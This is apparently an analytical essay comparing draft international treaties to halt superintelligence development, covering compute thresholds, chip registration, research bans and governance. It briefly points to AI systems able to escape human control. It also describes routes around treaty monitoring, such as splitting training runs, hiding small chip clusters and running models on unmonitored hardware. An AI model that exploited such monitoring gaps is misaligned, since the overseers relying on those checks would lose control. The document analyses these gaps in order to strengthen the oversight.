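|---|---|---|
| Compute limits that fall over time | 2023 letter | Compute-cap treaty: a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, reviewed every year |
| Joint safety laboratory | 2023 letter | Compute-cap treaty: research by an agency still to be negotiated |
| Compliance commission | 2023 letter | MIRI online draft: an agency with a council and a secretariat |
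| Ban on superintelligence | Statement on Superintelligence, ControlAI | MIRI agreement: Article I |
| Limits on self-improving AI | *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, AI Safety Connect | MIRI texts: limits on research into better AI methods |
| No AI control of nuclear launches | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | The treaty that legal scholars had ChatGPT draft |
| No AI posing as a human | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | No equivalent in the compute-cap treaty or MIRI agreement |
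| Strong public buy-in | Statement on Superintelligence | No equivalent in the compute-cap treaty or MIRI agreement |

Drafters found it easiest to use demands they could tie to something countable, such as arithmetic operations or chips. "Public buy-in" has remained a slogan because nobody has said how to measure it, whether by opinion polls, referendums or votes in parliament, or in which countries. The ban on AI posing as a human is clear enough to write down, but it belongs in a treaty about how people use AI, and both complete drafts are mainly about how powerful AI may become.

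A match in the table does not show that a letter inspired the clause. Hausenloy and colleagues, for example, proposed a compute limit and a joint facility about two weeks before the 2023 letter appeared.

### Does broad wording hide disagreement?

Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, criticised the Statement on Superintelligence soon after its launch, saying that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible unless there is worldwide coordination, but that such coordination would give some global body enormous power, which he considered worse. Signatories could avoid this choice because the statement does not mention enforcement. Ball also said that he would have kept quiet about a plain call never to build superintelligence. The condition that developers first show it to be safe worried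 him, because he could not see how the necessary research would continue under a ban.

The signatories' comments support the charge that they disagree. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said the proposal was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Bengio spoke of what scientists must do to advance safely towards superintelligence. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating it immoral and completely unnecessary. Kokotajlo signed, and nine months later recommended the slowdown under which companies would keep working towards superintelligence. If scientists declared superintelligence safe, the coalition would probably split.

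Company leaders have also been more willing to sign texts that require little. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Jackson (2025) noted in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* that neither had joined the red lines initiative, a call for binding rules, when it was launched.

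Tegmark replied for FLI that people can rightly demand a rule before they have worked out its details. He said campaigners called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". The writer Scott Alexander added that a vague statement shows people how many others share their concern, and that specific plans can come later. Kokotajlo agreed that the sentence was not a detailed policy. The red lines organisers similarly defend their vagueness because they want diplomats and scientists to write the definitions.

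Precise demands also have drawbacks. In its March 2023 letter, FLI asked for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Mowshowitz declined to sign the letter, and he writes that opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, including people who never wanted that pause.

Ball replied to Tegmark that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice, and this is the stronger part of his case. A country can ban child labour within its own borders and get most of the benefit, but a national ban on superintelligence does little if another country builds it. The MIRI agreement, published a few weeks after this exchange, partly supports his prediction. Its enforcement provisions give American and Chinese officials a veto over training runs in other countries. It would be much harder to get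 50,000 people to sign a text with that provision, even though it includes a right to withdraw.

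## Bans and limits on training compute

Inspectors must enforce a ban on superintelligence before anyone builds it. The drafts therefore pair a broad prohibition with a limit on something officials can count beforehand, nearly always the number of operations a developer uses to train a model.

### From a ban to a number

Article I of the MIRI agreement bans each party from developing or deploying superintelligence "by any means", or attempting to, and requires it to stop anyone else in its jurisdiction from doing so. The ban also covers work that brings superintelligence materially closer. Scher and colleagues included this wider ban because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so a developer might cross it by accident.

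Article II defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which excludes a program that can only beat every human at chess. Inspectors cannot test for the ability to destroy humanity, so the draft relies mostly on a presumption that unauthorised training above the limits in Article IV aims at superintelligence.

If a company secretly used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a translation model, other governments would need to show only the size of the training run and the lack of permission. They would not need to show what the model can do or what the company intended, and Article II makes no exception for a developer who can prove a harmless purpose. But a developer who somehow reached superintelligence with a tiny run would still breach Article I, although monitors would have little chance of noticing in time.

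Miotti's compute-cap treaty does not link its two bans in this way. It caps computation and also prohibits human-level AI, defined as AI that performs at a human level on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". The leading models of 2026 arguably fit that description already, in which case the parties would have to forbid their use however little computation went into them. A government that disagreed could point to the tasks at which those models still fail. The treaty gives no test to settle the disagreement, so in practice its parties would probably rely on the cap.

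### What Article IV allows

Article IV of the MIRI agreement sorts training runs by size. A training run is any process that adjusts a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Writing better prompts for a finished model does not count.

A run of less than 10²² FLOP needs no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer's government must report the run to the technical body before it starts and hand over all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. A hospital that wanted to train a model of this size on patient records would have to let foreign officials examine the records under supervision. The officials could not take the records away, or copy them without authorisation. If the hospital refused, the technical body could deny the run.

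American and Chinese inspectors must also approve the run in writing. The technical body agrees in advance on small changes the developer may make during the run, and it can ask for copies of the model at any stage. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body can halt that run or every run of the same type. Scher and colleagues do not define "worrisome", so the body has to judge a model's abilities, which the system was built to avoid. That judgment matters less here because these runs are all well below the size of the largest ones.

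One draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A party that discovers such a run would have to report and stop it, and the developer could resume only with the technical body's approval.

The agreement also covers existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues concluded that governments could not stop people from using these models but could stop them from making large improvements. The agreement therefore treats any further training of an older model as post-training, and bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the limit is about one-fortieth of the original training compute.

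A small amount of post-training can still matter a great deal. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that researchers understand the effects of post-training compute less well than the effects of pre-training compute. Article IV also limits each run without specifying whether successive runs on the same model count together. A developer could try to split 5 × 10²³ FLOP of post-training into six runs, each below the ban's threshold. Inspectors could refuse to approve those runs, but runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. A limit on the total for each model would close this gap.

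Some harmless projects need large runs, so the technical body may grant exceptions, or carve-outs, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carve-out can allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that officials will approve smaller runs. The head of the technical body decides which activities are safe, and either the United States or China can veto the decision. The earlier online draft has the same numerical limits but is stricter about carve-outs. Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires a two-thirds majority of the council, or ten of its fifteen members, to approve one.

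### Where other drafts draw the line

The compute-cap treaty also has two levels. Above 10²¹ FLOP, a developer must show that it follows suitable safeguards, which might include information security, outside audits and predictions of dangerous abilities. The treaty bans systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Each government must also prepare and regularly test an emergency plan for stopping a run before or immediately after it crosses the cap. The MIRI agreement is stricter at its lower level because foreign inspectors can refuse a run even if the developer follows every safeguard.

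Miotti makes no exception for older models. His cap covers possession and use as well as development, and the original GPT-4, released eight months before the draft, had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the usual way of counting operations, the treaty would have required OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, which millions of people were using. However, the treaty counts only 32-bit operations, which might have unintentionally exempted the model. Anyone who had downloaded an open model of similar size would have had to delete it, and no government could easily have checked that they had.

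Under TAISC, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could develop models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the review in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The laboratory could therefore train models with up to 250 times as much compute as anyone else. The review's own proposal, the conditional treaty, allows no exemption for an international laboratory.

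The conditional treaty would let government safety institutes choose the compute threshold, decide how to calculate it, and add other measures. Crossing the threshold would trigger audits during development, and officials would have access to the model's inner workings. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but governments have to pause development only if the institutes determine that it does. This leaves the burden of proof unclear when an institute is not convinced but cannot show that the risk is unacceptable.

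Existing laws have used higher thresholds for much weaker duties. The European Union's AI Act puts extra obligations on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The order set the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, but President Trump later revoked it. The MIRI agreement and the compute-cap treaty would ban models that the European law only regulates and some that the American order did not require developers to report.

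### What sixteen chips can do

How well the MIRI agreement's limits hold depends partly on what someone could do in secret with the 16 H100-equivalents that nobody has to declare. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. No training program keeps its chips busy all the time, and Scher and colleagues assume that they do useful work at 50% of their maximum speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The cluster's speed is then:

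16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

Dividing 10²² by this speed gives about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The ban at 10²⁴ is a hundred times higher and would take 730 days to reach. The same calculation shows the rough scale of the thresholds in the other drafts, assuming that 8-bit operations count in full.

| Threshold in FLOP | Draft | What happens above it | Time on 16 H100s |
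|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Compute-cap treaty | Developer must show safeguards | 18 hours |
| 10²² | MIRI agreement | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ | MIRI agreement | Ban on post-training | 73 days |
| 10²³ | TAISC | Joint laboratory only | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI agreement, compute-cap treaty | Ban | 2 years |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | TAISC | Ban, including for the joint laboratory | 50 years |
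| Set by safety institutes | Conditional treaty | Audits and a possible pause | Depends on the threshold |

MIRI considers a two-year run unprecedentedly long and thinks monitors might detect it, but admits that officials probably cannot reliably find clusters this small. The 10²² limit is set high enough that hobbyists would not break it by mistake.

A larger undeclared cluster would be much more dangerous. A thousand H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days at the same efficiency, and MIRI estimates that such a run would cost about a million dollars. A cap of 10²⁶ would be easier to enforce, because a run of that size takes roughly 100,000 chips. MIRI chose a lower cap, despite the harder enforcement, because it gives a wider margin of safety.

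### The caps and current models

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is very low by the standards of 2025 and 2026. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much compute, and training gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for download in August 2025, took about five times as much. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 20 times the limit TAISC would set even for its joint laboratory.

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend had continued for a year after Grok 4, the largest training run of mid-2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 2,500 times the cap. The actual figure may be lower. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 AI chips. Companies also need those chips for experiments and for answering customers'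 requests.

Outsiders often have to guess how much computation went into training a model. To find models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI looked for any that performed at least as well as models already known to exceed that level, then estimated their computation. A treaty would use computation to estimate ability, so this method reverses the inference the treaty relies on. Such an estimate would also be weak grounds for one government to accuse another of a violation, so the drafts depend on developers declaring their training runs and officials checking the chips.

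Smaller models are even harder to count. Epoch AI's projections cover only notable models, and it warns that there could easily be four times as many published models at 10²³ FLOP. The MIRI agreement would require a separate approval for every new run of that size, so inspectors could have far more work than public databases indicate.

MIRI set its cap far below the computation used to train the leading models of 2025, although it judged those models not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. One reason is that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would require. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. The other reason is that the same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year.

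### How better methods weaken a fixed cap

If better algorithms and data make training *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a training run at the cap achieves as much as a run using *gᵗ* times that compute would have at the start. To hold ability constant, officials would have to divide the original cap by *gᵗ*.

Scher and colleagues use a study of models from 2012 to 2023, which found that training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now could produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. A legal run would then match one that TAISC would today forbid to everybody. The 16 undeclared chips could train a model in 27 days that was as capable as one that originally took them two years, and the run would be far below the ban's threshold.

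Algorithmic progress may be faster than threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree on roughly three- to fourfold a year, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found much faster gains among models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it measured how quickly the smallest amount of computation used to reach that level fell. The median across levels was a sixteenfold gain a year, while a weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgment, was sixtyfold. The author forecast a twentyfold gain for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed in a discussion of the findings that threefold was too low for this type of progress.

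The difference between these rates is enormous after a few years.

| Yearly gain | What a 10²⁴ run is worth after three years | Cap needed to hold ability constant | Time until a legal run matches one the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 5.7 years |
| 10× | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 2.7 years |
| 20× | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.1 years |

The lower rows illustrate uncertainty more than they forecast progress. MIRI's analysis measures catch-up, or how little compute later developers need to reach a level that somebody has already reached, and a small run may not go on to overtake the frontier at the same pace. Developers may also tune newer models to well-known tests, which would exaggerate the gains. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI accepts that the yearly gain may be tenfold or more, but cautions that relaxing some statistical assumptions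 could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

Even the lowest of these rates is a problem for the compute-cap treaty's yearly reviews, because the ability of models trained at the cap would triple between meetings. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Some researchers recommend revising thresholds every couple of months.

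The MIRI agreement is meant to slow the progress by restricting research and limiting monitored training runs to approved techniques. Epoch AI thinks most of the gains may come from better data rather than new algorithms, so a ban on algorithm research alone might achieve little. Scher and colleagues partly anticipated this, since the methods they want to control include ways of selecting and generating data.

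Such controls cannot undo progress made before the agreement takes effect, because developers could keep using methods that already existed. MIRI expected its thresholds to enter into force one or two years after it published them. If training methods became twenty times more efficient each year, then after a two-year delay a 10²⁴ FLOP run would be equivalent to an earlier run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly the size of Grok 4's training run. MIRI calls its cap a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP will not be enough to build superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. If negotiations dragged on, the parties would need to set a lower cap than the one in the draft.

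### Is computation a good measure of danger?

Critics think compute thresholds regulate the wrong thing. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the Canadian AI company Cohere, divides the objection into three parts: compute does not determine a model's ability, ability does not determine risk, and FLOP are a flawed measure of compute.

A limit on training compute can miss capable models. MIRI itself describes DeepSeek-R1 as close to the frontier, yet training it took less than a hundredth of the computation that went into Grok 4 later the same year. A training limit also misses any capability a model gains by computing for longer when it answers.

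How much risk a model's abilities create depends on how people use it and what it is for. A compute cap could block a huge, harmless weather model while allowing a small model that specialises in designing viruses. Carve-outs can exempt the weather model, but they do not restrict the virus-design model. Failing to restrict such small models is a more serious problem for the compute-cap treaty, whose preamble covers human misuse of AI, than for the MIRI agreement, which is mainly concerned with systems powerful enough to escape human control.

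MIRI admits that the rules for counting FLOP still contain technical ambiguities. For example, a developer might use an older model to write millions of pages of training text for a new one. The MIRI agreement counts operations that adjust the new model's weights, but it is unclear whether it would also count the operations used to write the text.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews several alternatives to training compute thresholds, which have problems of their own. The number of parameters in a model (roughly, its weights) tends to rise with training compute but is harder for outsiders to monitor, and there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data. PauseAI's proposal includes a threshold based on a model's expected ability, but the group concedes that ability is hard to predict and that such a rule might be hard to enforce.

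Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit models' abilities directly, but their main reply to the critics is that nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training a model. Companies make forecasts by training small models and plotting how their prediction errors fall as computation grows. But an official would have to work out what a lower error rate means for abilities that matter, such as doing AI research unaided, which MIRI considers a major challenge. The forecasts also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, which they do not.

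A FLOP count is available before training begins, and officials can check it against the chips. Testing the finished model instead would avoid the need to forecast its dangers, but a dangerous system would already exist and might be impossible to contain. Governments would also have to control every use of it and any further training.

Tests are not yet reliable enough to use alone either. The British government's AI institute stated in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results. A model that does badly on a test of biological knowledge probably can't help someone build a weapon, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions is different from guiding a novice through laboratory work.

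This reply is a good argument for some limit that applies before training, but it does not show that the limit should be 10²⁴ or that runs above it should be banned. The conditional treaty uses computation only to select models for audits, which is a better use of a rough measure if the audits work. If they do not, a dangerous run could continue under that treaty, whereas the MIRI agreement would stop it along with many harmless ones.

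How closely a model's capability tracks its training compute also depends on the rest of the treaty. MIRI expects the two to be more closely related under its agreement than they are now, because restrictions on research would hold algorithms and, to some extent, data roughly constant. If researchers secretly kept improving their methods, models could become steadily more capable even if every declared run stayed within its limit.

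## Rules on chips, data centres and research

A limit on training works only while officials know where the chips are and training methods stay roughly the same. The MIRI agreement therefore regulates AI chips from manufacture to disposal (Articles V to VII) and restricts research that would let developers do more with fewer chips (Articles VIII and IX).

### From the factory to the scrapyard

Suppose Germany has joined the agreement and a robotics company in Munich orders 24 new H100s. Under Article VI, officials would start monitoring the chips during manufacture, from the production of the processors and their high-bandwidth memory through to their testing, packaging and assembly. A factory that officials could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap yearly production to prevent any country from stockpiling chips, withdrawing from the agreement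 and quickly getting ahead of the others in AI.

Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few factories are involved. Most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants can run. They acknowledge that China's growing chip industry is an exception.

Germany must give the coalition's technical body at least 14 days' notice before the chips are shipped to Munich. The body must approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it. Sales between parties are presumed acceptable, and sales to countries outside the agreement are presumed unacceptable. Article V sets no minimum size for the notice rule, so read literally it might cover the sale of one second-hand graphics card, but the commentary suggests the drafters had larger sales in mind.

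Transfers of chip-making machines need the agreement of every council member, even when both countries are parties. This rule is stricter than the one for chips because a factory can produce chips for decades, while a chip is useful for a few years. A country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

Article VI also requires authorisation to export other advanced chips to non-parties. It defines advanced chips as those made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes smartphone processors. Countries outside the agreement could therefore find it harder to buy ordinary electronics, which would put far more pressure on them to join than a ban on AI chips alone.

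The company's 24 chips form a covered chip cluster because together they exceed 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen chips in the same building would be at the limit and could stay unmonitored. The company could not escape the rule by putting 12 chips in each of two offices and linking them to work together, because the definition covers chips that share a site, have a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second or jointly run a task. Owners also may not split up an existing cluster or rotate chips between sites to avoid monitoring.

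Within 120 days after the agreement enters into force, each party must move its covered clusters into declared facilities and register them. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments update it at least every 90 days. If a country has too many facilities to monitor, the technical body can tell it to use fewer.

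Article VII governs what the chips do. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would watch the facility, and instruments would measure its power use and network traffic. The operator would declare what the chips had been running, and officials could repeat some of the work elsewhere to see whether the results matched. They could also slow the connections between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished one, so slow connections can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run.

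When a chip breaks, the company must continue to treat it as a working chip until officials certify its destruction. It may not throw the chip away or sell its parts without permission. Otherwise someone could report chips as broken, repair them and use them in secret.

### What owners would keep and lose

Companies would still own their chips and could use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where it is once officials had installed monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move to shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely.

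In exchange, owners would lose much of their control over where their chips are, what they run, and when they can be sold or scrapped. If inspectors could not establish that a cluster was obeying the rules, its owner would have to switch it off. The articles set no time limit for the shutdown and do not promise compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips or subsidise the electricity of owners who cooperate. They also note that the American constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. It is less clear whether this requirement would help a company that still owned its chips but could not turn them on.

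Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors. Few governments would sign without a concession like this, but rivals would most expect to find a secret project at these sites.

### Which research would become illegal

Article VIII defines Restricted Research as work that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

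- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to develop
- ways to spread training across many sites, or otherwise evade the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body's Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled Research may continue if the government monitors it and makes it available for review. Banned Research must stop, and nobody may fund, host, teach or publish it. Banning all of these activities closes a loophole for projects that cross borders, such as a company in one country that pays an engineer in another to operate chips in a third. The article does not list the topics in each class, so governments would sign before knowing how much research they had agreed to ban.

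The agreement allows and encourages application-specific research, such as work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. Article VIII of the earlier draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website has no such exemption and restricts even small improvements in the capability or efficiency of frontier models.

Exempt research can still lead to banned discoveries, because a method invented for one purpose may work for many others. Google researchers introduced the transformer design mainly as a better way to translate between languages. Under Article VIII, their project might have been exempt but the resulting design banned. Article IX requires each government to set up a secure channel for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries.

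Article IX also requires penalties severe enough to deter violations. A footnote suggests that governments might consider extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence at humanity's expense.

### Checking on researchers

The United States and China would interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in neighbouring fields. A researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. Officials could also track where these people work and place full-time auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

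Auditors can monitor AI researchers closely only if there are few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Auditors could follow the technical staff at the top companies closely, but not everyone with basic technical knowledge.

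*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures, including automated review of companies' code, advance registration of research plans, sting operations and lie detectors. Scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening, but Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. He puts most faith in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for secret projects, and in automated monitoring for declared organisations.

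One of his more promising ideas is to examine the code of every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A team might discover a better method in secret, but it would probably want a large cluster to make full use of it, and large clusters would be inspected. The check would miss a team that did everything on hidden chips.

Scher guesses that a criminal ban alone would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. It is also of little use for predicting how much research would continue if a government ordered its own scientists to carry on.

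### What other proposals regulate

Many proposals include chip tracking, but few go as far as the MIRI agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international agreements, most of them policy plans or technical studies rather than treaty texts.

| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Registry of chip locations | Seven of eight |
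| Tracking of chip production | Six of eight |
| Limits on chip production | MIRI agreement and one other |
| Moving chips into monitored facilities | MIRI agreement only |
| Monitoring researchers' employment | MIRI agreement and an earlier paper that Scher co-wrote |

Restrictions on research are less common than rules on chips and data centres. The compute-cap treaty relies on reviews of its cap instead of restricting research, and the four components of the open letter linked to TAISC include neither a chip register nor a research ban. MAGIC and the Forethought draft would concentrate research in their joint projects rather than end it. Outside MIRI's own texts, the nearest equivalent is the red lines organisers' demand for limits on recursive self-improvement, which has no draft clause.

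### Small clusters are hard to find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of chip rules into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding chips that are already hidden. They conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first task to fail as violations required less computation. Officials can cut the power to a known facility or halt production at a handful of factories, but a small cluster can be hidden in an ordinary building.

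The timetable in an appendix to the MIRI agreement reflects this difficulty. The last column below uses the same assumptions about chip speed as the agreement's training limits.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Planned registration | Satellites and aircraft | Sales records | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | 1.2 days |
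| 1,000 | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Very useful | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | Not useful | Somewhat useful | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | Not useful | Somewhat useful | 2 years |

The appendix contradicts Article V, which requires every covered cluster to be registered within 120 days. A government that followed the appendix's timetable for its smallest clusters would break the agreement. Negotiators would need to choose one deadline, and the longer one is more realistic.

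Public information gives some idea of how large a search for chips would be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI located facilities containing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so governments could find many more. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. If 1% of the total were hidden in groups of 16, inspectors would have to find about 12,600 sites.

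Smuggling adds to the problem because it leaves no reliable sales records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

In his August 2025 talk, Scher described an earlier version of the treaty that set the threshold at eight H100-equivalents. The published agreement raised it to 16, partly because smaller clusters are even harder to find, but its commentary says officials might have to return to eight.

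A small cluster would need years to train a large model, but research needs much less computation. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of these innovations with less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity. A team could therefore do a lot of banned research on a cluster it did not have to declare. Its progress might still be limited, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and testing them properly takes more chips.

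### Running models instead of training them

The MIRI agreement regulates training new models much more strictly than using existing ones. Its authors judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. If that judgment is wrong or stops being true, people could use permitted models to do banned research.

Article VIII would still ban that research, whether a person or an AI system did it, but compliance would be harder to check for an AI system. Officials can interview human researchers and track their jobs, whereas an AI system has no employment record and anyone with its weights can copy it. Slowing the connections between chips does not help either, because that method is designed to leave inference possible.

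Inference also needs far less hardware than training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. He puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the agreement leaves unmonitored, have 1.28 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold such a model, so they could run some of the most capable open models.

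The agreement measures clusters by speed and sets no limit on their memory. Barnett mentions a memory limit for unmonitored clusters as a way to hinder training across many sites. The limit would also make it harder to run large models in secret, although developers could respond by making capable models smaller.

Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on the original assumption. Scher, the agreement's lead author, wrote in June that the leading companies were trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers, though people were still important to the process. He expected that AI systems would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Yet the version of the agreement that Scher and colleagues published in July still describes the plan as technically sufficient "if implemented today", though they may simply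 not have updated the wording.

Barnett, who also helped write the agreement, assumed in August that existing models were still safe enough to run. But his definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any that could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, or could be modified to do so. A model that does a large part of a leading company's research would come close to meeting that definition.

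Scher and Barnett both work at MIRI, which has long argued for acting early, so their papers are not independent confirmation. Their concession is more credible, however, because it concerns a weakness in their own plan. The assumption was reasonable in 2025, but it is a poor basis for a treaty that could not take effect before 2027.

Governments could try to monitor inference as well. Scher suggests software that examines what users ask and what models answer, or chips that run only approved models. He also suggests preventing developers from training models that can do AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data. Limiting code would also make the models worse at ordinary programming, one of their most valuable uses. Checks on inference work only on chips that officials have found, which makes it more important to search for small clusters.

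Waiting makes the problem harder to reverse. Developers routinely make many copies of a model during training, and Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted. If a company trained a model that could do AI research on its own and then promised to delete it, other governments would have to trust the company or monitor inference indefinitely.

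### The case against banning research

The ban on research is probably the most controversial part of the agreement. Scher said in his talk that people often respond that nobody could ever ban AI research. The objection is partly practical and partly about freedom. Article VIII would stop scientists from publishing and teaching certain ideas, some of which might have no direct connection to a dangerous system. Officials would decide what the ban covers and could change its scope.

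In the United States, such a ban might violate the constitutional protection of free speech. American law already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The government used that law in 1979 to try to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A later dispute over publishing encryption software also ended without a final ruling. Scher concludes that the constitutional question remains open. Even if courts accepted secrecy for bomb designs, they might not accept it for general methods of training software.

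Scher and colleagues reply that a limit on computation would fail without limits on research. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that they assume, a cluster one-third the size could do the same work after a year, so officials would have to lower the monitoring limit to match:

16 → 5.3 → 1.8 → 0.6 H100-equivalents

After three years, a single H100 would exceed the limit. Eventually officials would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if possible. On this view, restricting the work of thousands of specialists protects everyone else from much more intrusive surveillance.

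The agreement also allows officials to extend the restrictions beyond machine learning, because a different approach to AI might need so few chips that monitoring them would reveal nothing. Extending the restrictions would also subject many more scientists to them, including some whose work may never become dangerous.

The reply is a convincing answer to anyone who wants a lasting cap on AI but no limits on research. It will not persuade people who reject a long halt, and it does not show that a ban would work. Scher called verification of the ban a big question mark in 2025, and in 2026 he was still uncertain how easy it would be. He also warned that governments could misuse the checks to suppress legitimate research or persecute political opponents.

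The ban could also interfere with alignment research, which the halt is supposed to make time for. Article VIII does not explicitly exempt this research. Much of it would fall outside the restrictions, but some alignment methods also make models more capable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers helps it follow instructions and makes it more useful for almost any task. The Research Controls division would have to decide whether such an improvement counted as safety research or as a banned advance.

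## Who decides: councils, agencies and voting

Under the MIRI agreement, officials in its technical body would decide which research to ban, and that body would answer to the United States and China. Other drafts give the final decision to fifteen governments, to shareholders or to an agency that nobody has designed yet.

| Text | Who decides | Votes needed | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Executive Council, initially the United States and China | Consensus | Council members |
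| MIRI online draft | Council of fifteen, elected in part by a conference of all parties | Majority for most decisions, two-thirds for some | All parties, on a scale based on UN dues |
| Compute-cap treaty | Agency still to be negotiated | Not specified | Not specified |
| MAGIC | The consortium | Not specified | Member states, in shares not specified |
| TAISC open letter | Compliance commission and joint laboratory | Not specified | Not specified |
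| Forethought draft | Board of countries with more than 1% of the investment | Majority of votes weighted by equity, two-thirds for major decisions | Investors, in proportion to equity |

### Two members with vetoes

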